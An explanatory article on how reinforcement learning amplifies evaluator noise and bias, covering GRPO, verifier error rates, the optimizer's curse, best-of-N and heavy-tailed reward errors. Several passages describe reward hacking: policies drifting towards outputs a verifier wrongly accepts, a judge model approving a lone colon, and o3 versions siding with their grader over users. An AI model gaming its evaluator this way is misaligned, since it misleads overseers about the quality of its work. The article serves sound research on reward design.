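# Feedback Amplification in Learning Systems: How Optimisation Magnifies Noise, Bias and Precision in Evaluation

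## What does it mean for a learning system to amplify its feedback?

Feedback amplification occurs when a learning system turns small differences in the scores it receives into large differences in what it does. This can happen wherever a system repeats a cycle of trying things, having them scored, and doing more of what scored well. A poultry breeder who hatches eggs only from the best layers completes the cycle once a generation, while a company training a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can complete it many times a day. The score combines merit, luck and the scorer's mistakes in a single number, and the cycle acts on that number without separating them.

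### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this cycle. A policy is the learner's current rule for producing outputs. For a language model, the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible reply. If asked for half of seven, a model might write "3.5" with probability 0.6, "7/2" with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer with probability 0.1. An evaluator scores the outputs. It can be a person, a program, another trained model, or a physical test, such as whether a robot's gripper holds a cup. In each round, the model produces several replies, the evaluator scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make the better-scored replies more probable. The next round starts from the adjusted policy.

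Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on a reward model. Human raters compare pairs of replies, and engineers train a second model to predict which reply the raters would prefer. This reward model then scores each new reply, giving perhaps 7.1 to a courteous explanation and 5.8 to a curt one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a verifier, which only accepts or rejects. It might compare the last line of a solution with an answer key, or run a program against unit tests, which check that the program gives the right result for known inputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, explains that verifiable rewards are appealing because they take little computation, need no human annotation, and, as many researchers have assumed, are hard for a model to game.

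The true reward is what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the score the learner trains on. The two can easily differ. For example, if the answer key holds "0.5" and the verifier compares characters, it rejects "1/2". Rejecting a good output like this is a false negative, and accepting a bad one is a false positive. Gupta and Joshi point out that defining the true reward also involves a decision. If the designer cares about valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive, even though the answer matches the key.

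Most current methods do not apply raw scores directly. They first turn each score into an advantage, which measures how far an output stands above or below the average for the same prompt. The usual recipe for this in RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" for improving reasoning. GRPO samples a group of G replies to one prompt, collects their scores r₁ to r_G, and computes

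$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where m is the mean of the group's scores and s is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose a verifier accepts two replies out of eight. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted reply gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. Training then pushes the probability of the accepted replies up and that of the rejected ones down.

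Subtracting the mean leaves only the differences between scores within a group, so an evaluator that adds ten points to every essay changes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the original size of those differences. If a reward model scores half a group at 7.10 and the other half at 7.12, the advantages are −1 and +1, just as they would be for scores of 2 and 9. A lone accepted reply in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, whether it is a rare correct solution or a wrong one that the verifier accepted by mistake. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation. When every reply gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens especially on tasks that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.

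Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving its probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, normally the model as it stood before this training. If one reply in a hundred opened with a compliment at the start and ninety in a hundred do so now, the penalty applies to that change regardless of how the evaluator scored the compliments. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, describes the GRPO objective as a balance between a term that favours replies with above-average reward and a term that limits drift from the reference model. However, *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* reports that many implementations set the penalty's weight to zero.

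### From 52 against 48 to 55 to 1

Suppose a policy can answer in only two ways, A and B, and starts at even odds. The evaluator accepts A 52% of the time and B 48% of the time, and each round multiplies the odds of A against B by the exponential of that score gap, e^0.04, or about 1.04. One round raises A's share only from 50% to 51%, but ten rounds raise it to 60% and fifty to 88%. After 100 rounds the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and A makes up 98% of the system's output, even though the evaluator still accepts A 52% of the time and B 48%.

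The calculation is the same whatever causes the gap. Suppose A is answers written as decimals and B is answers written as fractions. The decimals may be right more often, or both may be right equally often and the verifier may mishandle one format.

| Source of the 4-point gap | Decimals truly right | Fractions truly right | True reward, start and round 100 | Verifier's error rate, start and round 100 |
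|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals are right more often | 52% | 48% | 50%, then 51.9% | 0%, then 0% |
| Verifier rejects 1 in 13 correct fractions | 52% | 52% | 52%, then 52% | 2%, then 0.1% |
| Verifier accepts 1 in 13 wrong decimals | 48% | 48% | 48%, then 48% | 2%, then 3.9% |

The share of accepted answers rises from 50% to 51.9% in every row, so an engineer watching the training scores could not tell the rows apart. Both faulty verifiers judge 98% of outputs correctly at the start. When the verifier rejects good fractions, its error rate falls almost to zero because the policy stops writing the fractions that the verifier misjudges. An audit at round 100 would find a nearly perfect verifier and a model that has dropped fractions for no good reason. When the verifier accepts bad decimals, its error rate nearly doubles because the policy moves towards the outputs where the verifier makes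 its errors.

A gap of four points is a reasonable assumption. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The audit shows that notation alone can change acceptance by far more than four points, but it tested prepared rewrites rather than the replies of a model in training, so it does not measure the gap that any particular policy would encounter.

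In *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write that optimisation "amplifies slight differences" between what people say they want and what they really want. They identify this effect with Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. They add that even when a proxy correlates closely with the goal, optimising it strongly may not bring the goal nearer.

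Their claim does not include a rate. The worked example gives one, and it also shows that amplifying an error does not necessarily make the outputs worse, because the true reward stays constant in both faulty rows. The true reward falls only if the evaluator favours the worse behaviour. Suppose decimals are right only 30% of the time but the verifier accepts 52% of them, while fractions are right 48% of the time and the verifier judges them correctly. Over the same 100 rounds, the true reward then falls from 39% to about 30% while the accepted share rises. Researchers call this pattern reward hacking.

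The rule that multiplies the odds is a simplification. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the plain policy gradient, where the push on a behaviour equals its advantage times its current probability, because a behaviour that the policy seldom produces is seldom reinforced. With two behaviours, the logarithm of the odds then grows each round by 2p(1 − p) times the gap, where p is A's share. That is half the gap at even odds, and it shrinks as A takes over. At the same step size, the odds reach about 5 to 1 after 100 rounds and 55 to 1 after roughly 780. A still takes over, but much more slowly than under the simplified rule.

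A KL penalty, by contrast, changes where the process stops. If the objective is the average score minus a weight β times the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds by e^(gap/β). For a 4-point gap, this limits the odds to 55 to 1 again when β is 0.01, and to 2.7 to 1, or 73% for A, when β is 0.04. The limit is the same whether or not the advantage is deserved, so a designer who tightens the penalty to contain a verifier's mistakes also gives up some real improvement.

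### Steady gaps and random ones

Real scores fluctuate because the evaluator sees only a few outputs of each kind in a round, and a human rater may judge the same reply differently from one day to the next. Suppose the measured gap in each round is 0.04 plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about what results when a verifier passes or fails two outputs of each kind per round. The standard deviation is more than twelve times the true gap, so A scores higher in only about 53% of rounds.

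Over n rounds the steady part adds up to 0.04n. The random errors partly cancel. If they are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of their sum is 0.5√n. The steady part overtakes the noise when

$$0.04\,n = 0.5\sqrt{n}, \qquad n = \left(\frac{0.5}{0.04}\right)^2 \approx 156.$$

At round 100, where the noiseless calculation gave odds of 55 to 1, the noise is still larger than the steady push. The push on the logarithm of the odds is 4, and the scatter is 5. B would be ahead in about one training run in five. In about one run in eighteen, B would lead by 55 to 1 or more, a strong habit produced only by luck. By round 625 the push is 25 and the scatter is 12.5, and B leads in only about 2% of runs.

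Smaller steps help here. If each round applies only a tenth of the measured gap, training needs 1,000 rounds to bring the steady push to 4, but the scatter by then is only 1.6, and B leads in fewer than 1% of runs. Geodesic saw the same tendency in simulations where two equally rewarded behaviours started at equal probability. Runs drifted to quite different mixtures depending on their early samples, and varied less with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Smaller steps don't reduce the effect of a recurring mistake, however. A verifier that rejects one in thirteen correct fractions pushes the model just as far on the slow schedule, and more reliably, because there is less noise to offset the push.

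The square root depends on the errors being independent, and in practice they often are not. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight replies to the same prompt, although the shared difficulty of the prompt may account for part of that. Errors that tend to occur together cancel more slowly, and an error that occurs every time does not cancel at all, so it counts as part of the steady gap.

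### Random error, systematic error and discrimination

An evaluation error is random if it depends on no feature of the output or the task other than whether the output is good. For example, a rater who accidentally enters the wrong verdict one time in twenty makes random errors. These errors add scatter to the scores and shrink the average gap between good and bad outputs by a factor known as Youden's J. An error is systematic if it does depend on some other feature, as when a verifier rejects answers written as fractions. Gupta and Joshi, who take the distinction from an earlier experiment by Egashira and colleagues, observe that training can teach a policy to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one, because it has no pattern to learn. They call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For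 example, some language models that act as judges can be led to approve a reply consisting of a single colon, which any policy can produce.

Discrimination is how well the evaluator separates the outputs that the current policy produces, and it is distinct from error. An answer key with no mistakes has no discrimination if the model gets every sum right, because all the advantages are zero. A rater who sometimes clicks the wrong reply by accident still has some, because good replies win more often than bad ones over many comparisons. Discrimination can also change when the evaluator does not. Unit tests that separated good programs from bad early in training may pass every program later, when the only remaining faults are ones the tests don't cover.

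### Reward as a target or as a force

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that for the usual training methods it is a mistake to take "maximising a score" to mean that the system wants the score. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, and those were about rubbish and bins, not the button. In this account, reward "chisels" habits into the learner. Turner does not expect the finished system to care mainly about reward, that is, to prefer reward without the task to the task without reward.

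Turner grants that training selects for systems that score highly, but argues that it selects equally for everything that reliably goes with reward, such as reaching the goal. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness, but did not produce creatures that pursue genetic fitness as such.

The experimental evidence is limited and mixed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI devised a test that compares versions of a model with different amounts of RLVR. Each version is taught that its grader likes one thing and that its users or another authority like something else. In OpenAI's o3, later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not replicate the effect.

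Amplification works the same way whichever view is correct. The update depends on an output's score, the scores of its neighbours and the probability the policy gave it, but not on the policy's motive. A policy that writes decimals out of habit therefore receives the same update for the same outputs as one that writes them because it predicts the verifier's verdict. Turner's account implies this too, since it holds that reward reshapes the learner under any algorithm that computes local updates from reward. Other work on training dynamics is compatible with both views. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats an AI's decisions as the product of cognitive patterns that gain and lose influence through selection. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal way to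 measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

The dispute does affect which errors the loop can amplify. Multiplying the odds of a behaviour that never occurs leaves them at zero, so a policy shaped only by past reinforcement can amplify only the errors it has happened to encounter. A policy that reasons about its evaluator might search for new ones. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, suggests that training on a wider variety of tasks makes this kind of reasoning more likely to win out over task-specific habits, because it helps on every task while each habit helps on only a few.

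## When the highest score is chosen, how much of it is merit and how much is luck?

The simplest form of selection is to score a set of options once and keep the one with the highest score. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes N replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring reply. This doesn't change the language model, so no habit builds up from round to round, and the only question is how much of the winning score reflects quality.

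### Reliability

Suppose each option's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Both are measured from their averages, so an average option has quality 0 and the average error is 0. If quality and error vary by the same amount, each accounts for half of the score on average, so an option that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2.

The same reasoning covers unequal cases. If quality has three times the variance of the error, it behaves like the sum of three independent pieces that each vary as much as the error does. The score is then a sum of four interchangeable pieces, three of them quality, so quality accounts for three quarters of any score on average. In general, the expected quality of an option that scored s is

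$$E[Q \mid s] = \lambda s, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

The fraction λ is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. It depends on the options as well as the evaluator. If a rater's errors and the applicants' quality both have variance 1, the reliability is 0.5. On a shortlist of similar applicants, whose quality has variance 0.25, the same rater's reliability falls to 0.2.

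One way to estimate reliability is to score everything twice, because the correlation between two independent sets of scores equals λ. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.59 between the committees' average scores, so the judgements they shared accounted for not much more than half of the variance. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (49.5% in 2014, compared with the 48.1% that Arbuzov calculates from the correlation alone). These correlations probably overstate how reliably reviewers judge quality, because any bias the committees share, such as a taste for long proofs, also raises their agreement.

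Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply the same arithmetic to reward models. They write the proxy reward as the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and derive the true reward to expect from an output whose proxy reward is x̂:

$$E[X \mid \hat{x}] = E[X] + (\hat{x} - E[X] - E[Z])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)} + \varepsilon.$$

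When both averages are zero, this is λ times the score. The remainder ε is zero if the noise is normal, and negligible if the noise stays within a narrow enough range. Gao and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that optimisation goes partly into true reward and partly into noise, in proportion to their variances. They call the shortfall regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean.

The formula also implies that the expected true reward always rises with the proxy reward. But in their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so they conclude that noise of this kind cannot have been the only error.

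### The optimizer's curse

Even when an evaluator's estimates are right on average for every option, the highest estimate can be too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and illustrated it with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

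The disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, it is 0.56 standard deviations with two worthless options, 1.54 with ten and about two with thirty.

The optimizer's curse can arise even when the options have real value and the errors aren't normally distributed. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option, which has the highest estimate, has a true value no higher than the truly best option's, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and the errors don't affect which option is truly best. The chosen option's error therefore averages zero or more.

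Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their paper also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, and a mistake in the simulation made those results too small. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The expected disappointment rose from 0.22 to 0.54 for options one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 for options two standard deviations apart. The figure of 0.85 for equal options did not change.

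Errors that all the options share don't change which one is chosen. Suppose two options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the higher estimate averages 0.5. If the errors are always the same, the higher estimate averages zero.

### The best of a hundred

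Suppose a model writes 100 replies whose quality has a variance of 1, and a rater scores each reply once with an error variance of 1. The variances add to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winning reply an average lead of about 3.55 points. Quality accounts for half the variance in scores (a reliability of 0.5), so on average half of that lead is quality and half is luck.

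If nine independent ratings of each reply are averaged, the error variance falls to 1/9 and the reliability rises to 0.9.

| Evaluation of each reply | Reliability | Winner's average score | Quality | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 0.5 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Average of nine ratings | 0.9 | 2.64 | 2.38 | 0.26 |
| Perfect measurement | 1 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |

As the evaluation improves, the winner's score falls but the winner's quality rises. An engineer who picked the evaluator with the highest-scoring winner would therefore pick the worst evaluator.

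Adding more replies raises the winner's quality and luck in the same proportion. With 10,000 replies and one rating each, the winner averages 2.72 of quality and 2.72 of luck, which is about 50% more of each than with 100 replies. The growth is slow because the scores are normally distributed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-N sampling, cites the standard result that the highest of N draws from a normal distribution averages at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean.

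*Feedback Over Form* (2026) shows the effect of choosing candidates on few measurements. It used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good arrangements of small language models for writing code. Each candidate was scored in a single run on 25 problems, so one lucky answer added four points. When the researchers ran the main configurations again and averaged five runs, scores dropped by 5–7%. The best arrangement after retesting did not come from the search run with the highest score.

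*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) searched for reward functions by two methods and retested three finalists from each under new random conditions. The finalists from the evolutionary method, the best of which had first scored 0.71, lost 0.10 to 0.18 points, while those from random search gained 0.02 to 0.11. The optimizer's curse predicts losses in both groups, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The paper suggests that the new random conditions may have differed from the old ones.

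### Repeated selection

Animal and plant breeders have a formula for what happens when the winners become the parents of the next round:

$$\text{response} = \text{heritability} \times \text{selection differential}.$$

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average. Heritability, which corresponds to reliability, is the share of a trait's variance that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on to their offspring. The response is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If trout on a farm average 400 grams, the farmer breeds from fish that average 500, and the heritability is 0.3, the next generation will average 430. The other 70 grams came from things like a good place at the feeder, which the offspring don't inherit.

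Luck of this kind slows the farmer's progress without changing the balance of traits the farmer breeds. Suppose growth rate and resistance to disease both add to a trout's weight, and a fish's place at the feeder depends on neither. Heavy fish will then be better than average in both traits. More luck at the feeder weakens the link between weight and each trait to the same degree, so growth and resistance improve more slowly but in the same proportion to each other. If the farmer always breeds from the same share of fish, progress is √λ times what it would be with perfect measurement, where λ is the reliability, so a reliability of 0.25 halves the rate of progress.

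A measurement error can recur in the next generation if its source is inherited. If the scale reads too high for dark fish, the farmer will choose more dark parents, their offspring will also be dark, and the scale will overstate their weight too.

The formula describes averages. In a small breeding stock, the fish that happened to feed well may also happen to have short fins, and they will pass those on. The same kind of luck let the worse answer format lead in some runs of the previous section's noisy example.

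*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the breeder's equation to systems in which a language model proposes several changes, tests them and keeps the one that scores highest. The paper's formula compares the winner with the average proposal, which may be worse than the existing system. Suppose proposals lower performance by 5 points on average, the winner scores 10 points above that average, and the reliability is 0.3. The winner appears to improve performance by 5 points, but only 3 points of its 10-point lead are real, so adopting it lowers performance by 2 points.

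A rule that accepts any change with a positive measured gain runs the same risk. In the paper's example, a single harmful change is tested with noise whose standard deviation equals the harm, and it passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, the error in its favour is about 1.53 times the harm on average, so the change looks like an improvement roughly half as large as the damage it does. Luck can make the system worse here because most of the available changes are harmful.

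### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the winner's estimate with Bayesian statistics, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of how good such options usually are, and combines it with each measurement according to how noisy the measurement is. When quality and error are both normal, the result is

$$\text{adjusted estimate} = \mu + \lambda (s - \mu),$$

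where μ is the prior average. A score of 3.55 in the best-of-100 example shrinks to 1.77, the winner's expected quality. If the prior is right, the disappointment disappears, because the adjusted estimate already allows for the luck that a high score implies. Choosing the highest adjusted estimate introduces no further bias.

Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. With many comparable options, an evaluator can estimate it from the scores themselves, because the variance of the scores minus the variance of the errors gives the variance of quality. Meta, for example, runs large numbers of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues use data from such tests to build the prior and give each test its own degree of shrinkage. They report less bias than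 existing methods, both in simulations and on Meta's data.

Shrinkage doesn't improve the choice when all the options are equally noisy, because it moves every score the same fraction of the way towards the same average, which doesn't change the order of the options. In GRPO, this correction has no effect at all, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

Adjusting scores for noise can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1. An option that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5. A rival that scores 5 with an error variance of 4 has a reliability of 0.2, so its expected quality is only 1.

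Arbuzov gives the extreme case of an auction in which ten bidders estimate the value of an item worth the same to each of them, and the highest estimate wins. If one bidder knows the value exactly and the other nine err at random, the informed bidder wins only when all nine estimate too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

### When large errors are common

So far, a higher score has always meant higher expected quality. That depends on the shape of the error distribution, especially its tails. Large errors become rare very quickly in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, but in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of financial losses, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so a single enormous error is less surprising.

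In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an evaluator that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold, and they assume that the error in the scores is independent of quality. They prove that if the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the kept outputs rises without limit as the threshold does. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the kept outputs instead approaches the average of all outputs, even though their scores keep rising.

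A high score can come from high quality or from a large error, and selection mostly finds whichever is more common. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 20 could combine a quality of 0 with an error of 20, or a quality of 3 with an error of 17. A quality of 3 is about 90 times rarer than a quality of 0. If errors are also normal, an error of 17 is so much more common than an error of 20 that the second combination is still far more likely. If errors follow a standard heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), an error of 17 is only about twice as common, so the score almost certainly comes from a large error on an output of ordinary quality. With these heavy-tailed errors, expected quality falls as the score rises, from about 0.4 at a score of 10 to about 0.2 at 20 and 0.04 at 100.

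*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-N sampling when quality has an upper limit, as when an answer can only be right or wrong. If scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's quality approaches the limit as N grows. With errors from the Laplace distribution, whose tail falls exponentially, it levels off somewhere between the average and the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises at first and then returns to the average, though sometimes too slowly to notice. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality clearly declined with the heaviest-tailed errors but only improved with milder heavy-tailed ones, even though it must eventually decline with those too.

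The KL penalty also fails under heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can then reach any average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting model, with almost no gain in true reward. It does this by producing outputs with enormous scores slightly more often. Best-of-N sampling is partly protected because it can only choose among the N outputs it draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for a broad class of rewards, the selected output's proxy reward grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of N.

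### When errors depend on quality

Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality is normally distributed with variance 1. The evaluator scores outputs perfectly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, and adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2 to the scores of those in between. The error averages zero at every level of quality.

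If we keep only outputs that score at least 6, about one draw in a billion qualifies by having a true quality of 6, while about one in 800 is a middling output with a lucky error. Nearly all the survivors are therefore middling, and a higher threshold makes the imbalance worse. Kwa and colleagues say that the survivors' quality tends to 0 as the threshold rises. Their assumptions lead to a limit of 1, because the best of the middling outputs need the least luck, but they are still right that harder selection gains nothing once quality reaches its limit.

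Choosing the highest score can be worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's errors are normally distributed and vary most at one level of quality, best-of-N sampling converges on that level as N grows. If the errors vary most for terrible outputs, it will eventually select terrible outputs.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate how soon the trouble begins. In their model, correct answers have the higher average score but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one after roughly n samples, where

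$$\ln n = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{difference between the two means}}{\text{difference between the two standard deviations}}\right)^2.$$

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, this takes about 3,000 samples, or about seven if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5.

The evidence on real reward models suggests that errors that depend on quality are a more immediate problem than heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a language model with a reward model called Starling 7B and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of heavy tails. But they doubt that the model's errors are independent of quality. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 replies to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the replies in the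 top eighth of scores were not worse than average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. In one of them, picking the program that a Starling 7B model scored highest gave correct code 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random. The spread of the top scores predicted these failures poorly, and finding them required checking which of the high-scoring programs worked.

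## Does random error change where training ends, or only how fast it gets there?

Best-of-N sampling uses the evaluator once, so any random error that helped the winner get chosen stays in the result. A training loop uses the evaluator in every round, which gives random errors many chances to cancel. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the remaining errors change only how fast a model learns or also where training ends. In its analysis of GRPO, a verifier with random errors leads to the same endpoint as a perfect one, but more slowly, provided that it is more likely to accept a good output than a bad one. Experiments support fairly well the claim that such a verifier moves training in the right direction. The claim about the endpoint is harder to test because real training runs may stop before reaching it.

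### From error rates to a direction

Let p be the probability that the policy's reply to a certain prompt is bad. The verifier accepts a good reply with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a bad one with probability FPR (the false positive rate). Youden's J is the difference between them:

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = 1 - \mathrm{FNR} - \mathrm{FPR},$$

where FNR is the false negative rate. A verifier that accepts 80% of good replies and 30% of bad ones has a J of 0.5.

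If an accepted reply scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, the average score is q = TPR − Jp, and the standard deviation of the scores is σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the average advantages of good and bad replies are

$$A_{\text{good}} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR} - q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}.$$

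The gap between the average advantages of good and bad replies is J/σ. When half of the replies are bad, the example verifier accepts 55% of all replies and σ is about 0.50. Good replies then get an average advantage of +0.5 and bad ones get −0.5, compared with +1 and −1 under a perfect verifier.

The gap then has to move the policy. With the plain policy gradient, which seldom reinforces what the policy seldom produces, each update changes the logarithm of the odds of a bad reply by −ηp(1 − p)J/σ, where η is the step size. Converting from log odds back to probability multiplies the change by p(1 − p) again, which gives Rad and colleagues' equation for how p changes with the number of updates t:

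$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Apart from J, every factor on the right is positive as long as the policy produces both good and bad replies, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, bad replies become steadily rarer and p approaches 0. If J is zero, there is no average push, only random drift. If J is below zero, good replies die out. Rad and colleagues also allow for competition among several kinds of good and bad reply, which changes the speed but not the direction.

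A more accurate verifier can have a lower J. Suppose 90% of a policy's replies are bad. A verifier that accepts 30% of replies at random judges 66% of them correctly, but its J is zero, so the policy can't learn from it which replies are good. A verifier that accepts every good reply and 80% of the bad ones judges only 28% correctly, but its J is 0.2, so training on its judgments still improves the policy on average.

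The equation gives the direction of training only at one moment. Even if a verifier starts with a J of 0.5, training will begin to make the policy worse if the policy later produces bad replies that the verifier accepts more often than good ones.

### How much slower?

Dividing the speed of learning under a noisy verifier by the speed under a perfect one, at the same p, leaves

$$\frac{\text{noisy speed}}{\text{perfect speed}} = J\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{perfect}}}{\sigma_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

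Rad and colleagues give this ratio as proportional to 1/J, which would mean that training is faster with worse verifiers. That must be a mistake, since they also say that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio as above for GRPO. They show that the ratio is J for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

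The doubling holds for the example verifier only when about half of the replies are good. Learning runs at 31% of its speed under a perfect verifier when 10% of replies are good, at 35% when 90% are good, and at only 12% when 99% are good. Under a perfect verifier, nearly all scores are the same once nearly all replies are good, so dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies the few remaining failures. A verifier that rejects a fifth of good replies keeps the scores varied, which removes this magnification and makes the last stretch so slow. In the long run, the share of bad replies falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier has no false negatives, and in proportion to 1/t if it has some.

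Solving the equation for the whole course of training shows that a policy trained with the example verifier needs 2.4 times as many updates as one trained with a perfect verifier to go from 10% good replies to 90%, and 5.4 times as many to go from 90% to 99%. If both runs stop when the policy with the perfect verifier reaches 90%, the other has reached only 36%, even though both would approach 100% with more training. A lower score after a fixed number of updates is therefore no evidence against "rate, not fate", but an engineer who can't train for longer still ends up with a worse model.

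With a KL penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training ends. The limit on the odds described earlier applies here, with J as the score gap. Under Dr. GRPO, training multiplies the starting odds of a good reply by at most e^(J/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model is right 20% of the time and β is 0.25, accuracy can reach at most 93% with a perfect verifier and 65% with the example verifier, however long training continues. Halving β would raise the example verifier's limit to 93%.

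El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors also lower the endpoint for GRPO with a KL penalty, although the policy remains better than the starting model as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues agree that the penalty creates an endpoint between the extremes. If J is negative, the penalty makes the policy settle somewhere below its starting accuracy instead of falling to zero.

### The code-generation experiment

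Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. The training set had 10,239 problems, and the model wrote eight programs for each. The researchers graded the programs with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt.

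| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative, as the equation predicts. But accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so we can't tell whether the runs with noisy verifiers would eventually have caught up. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the final level of accuracy.

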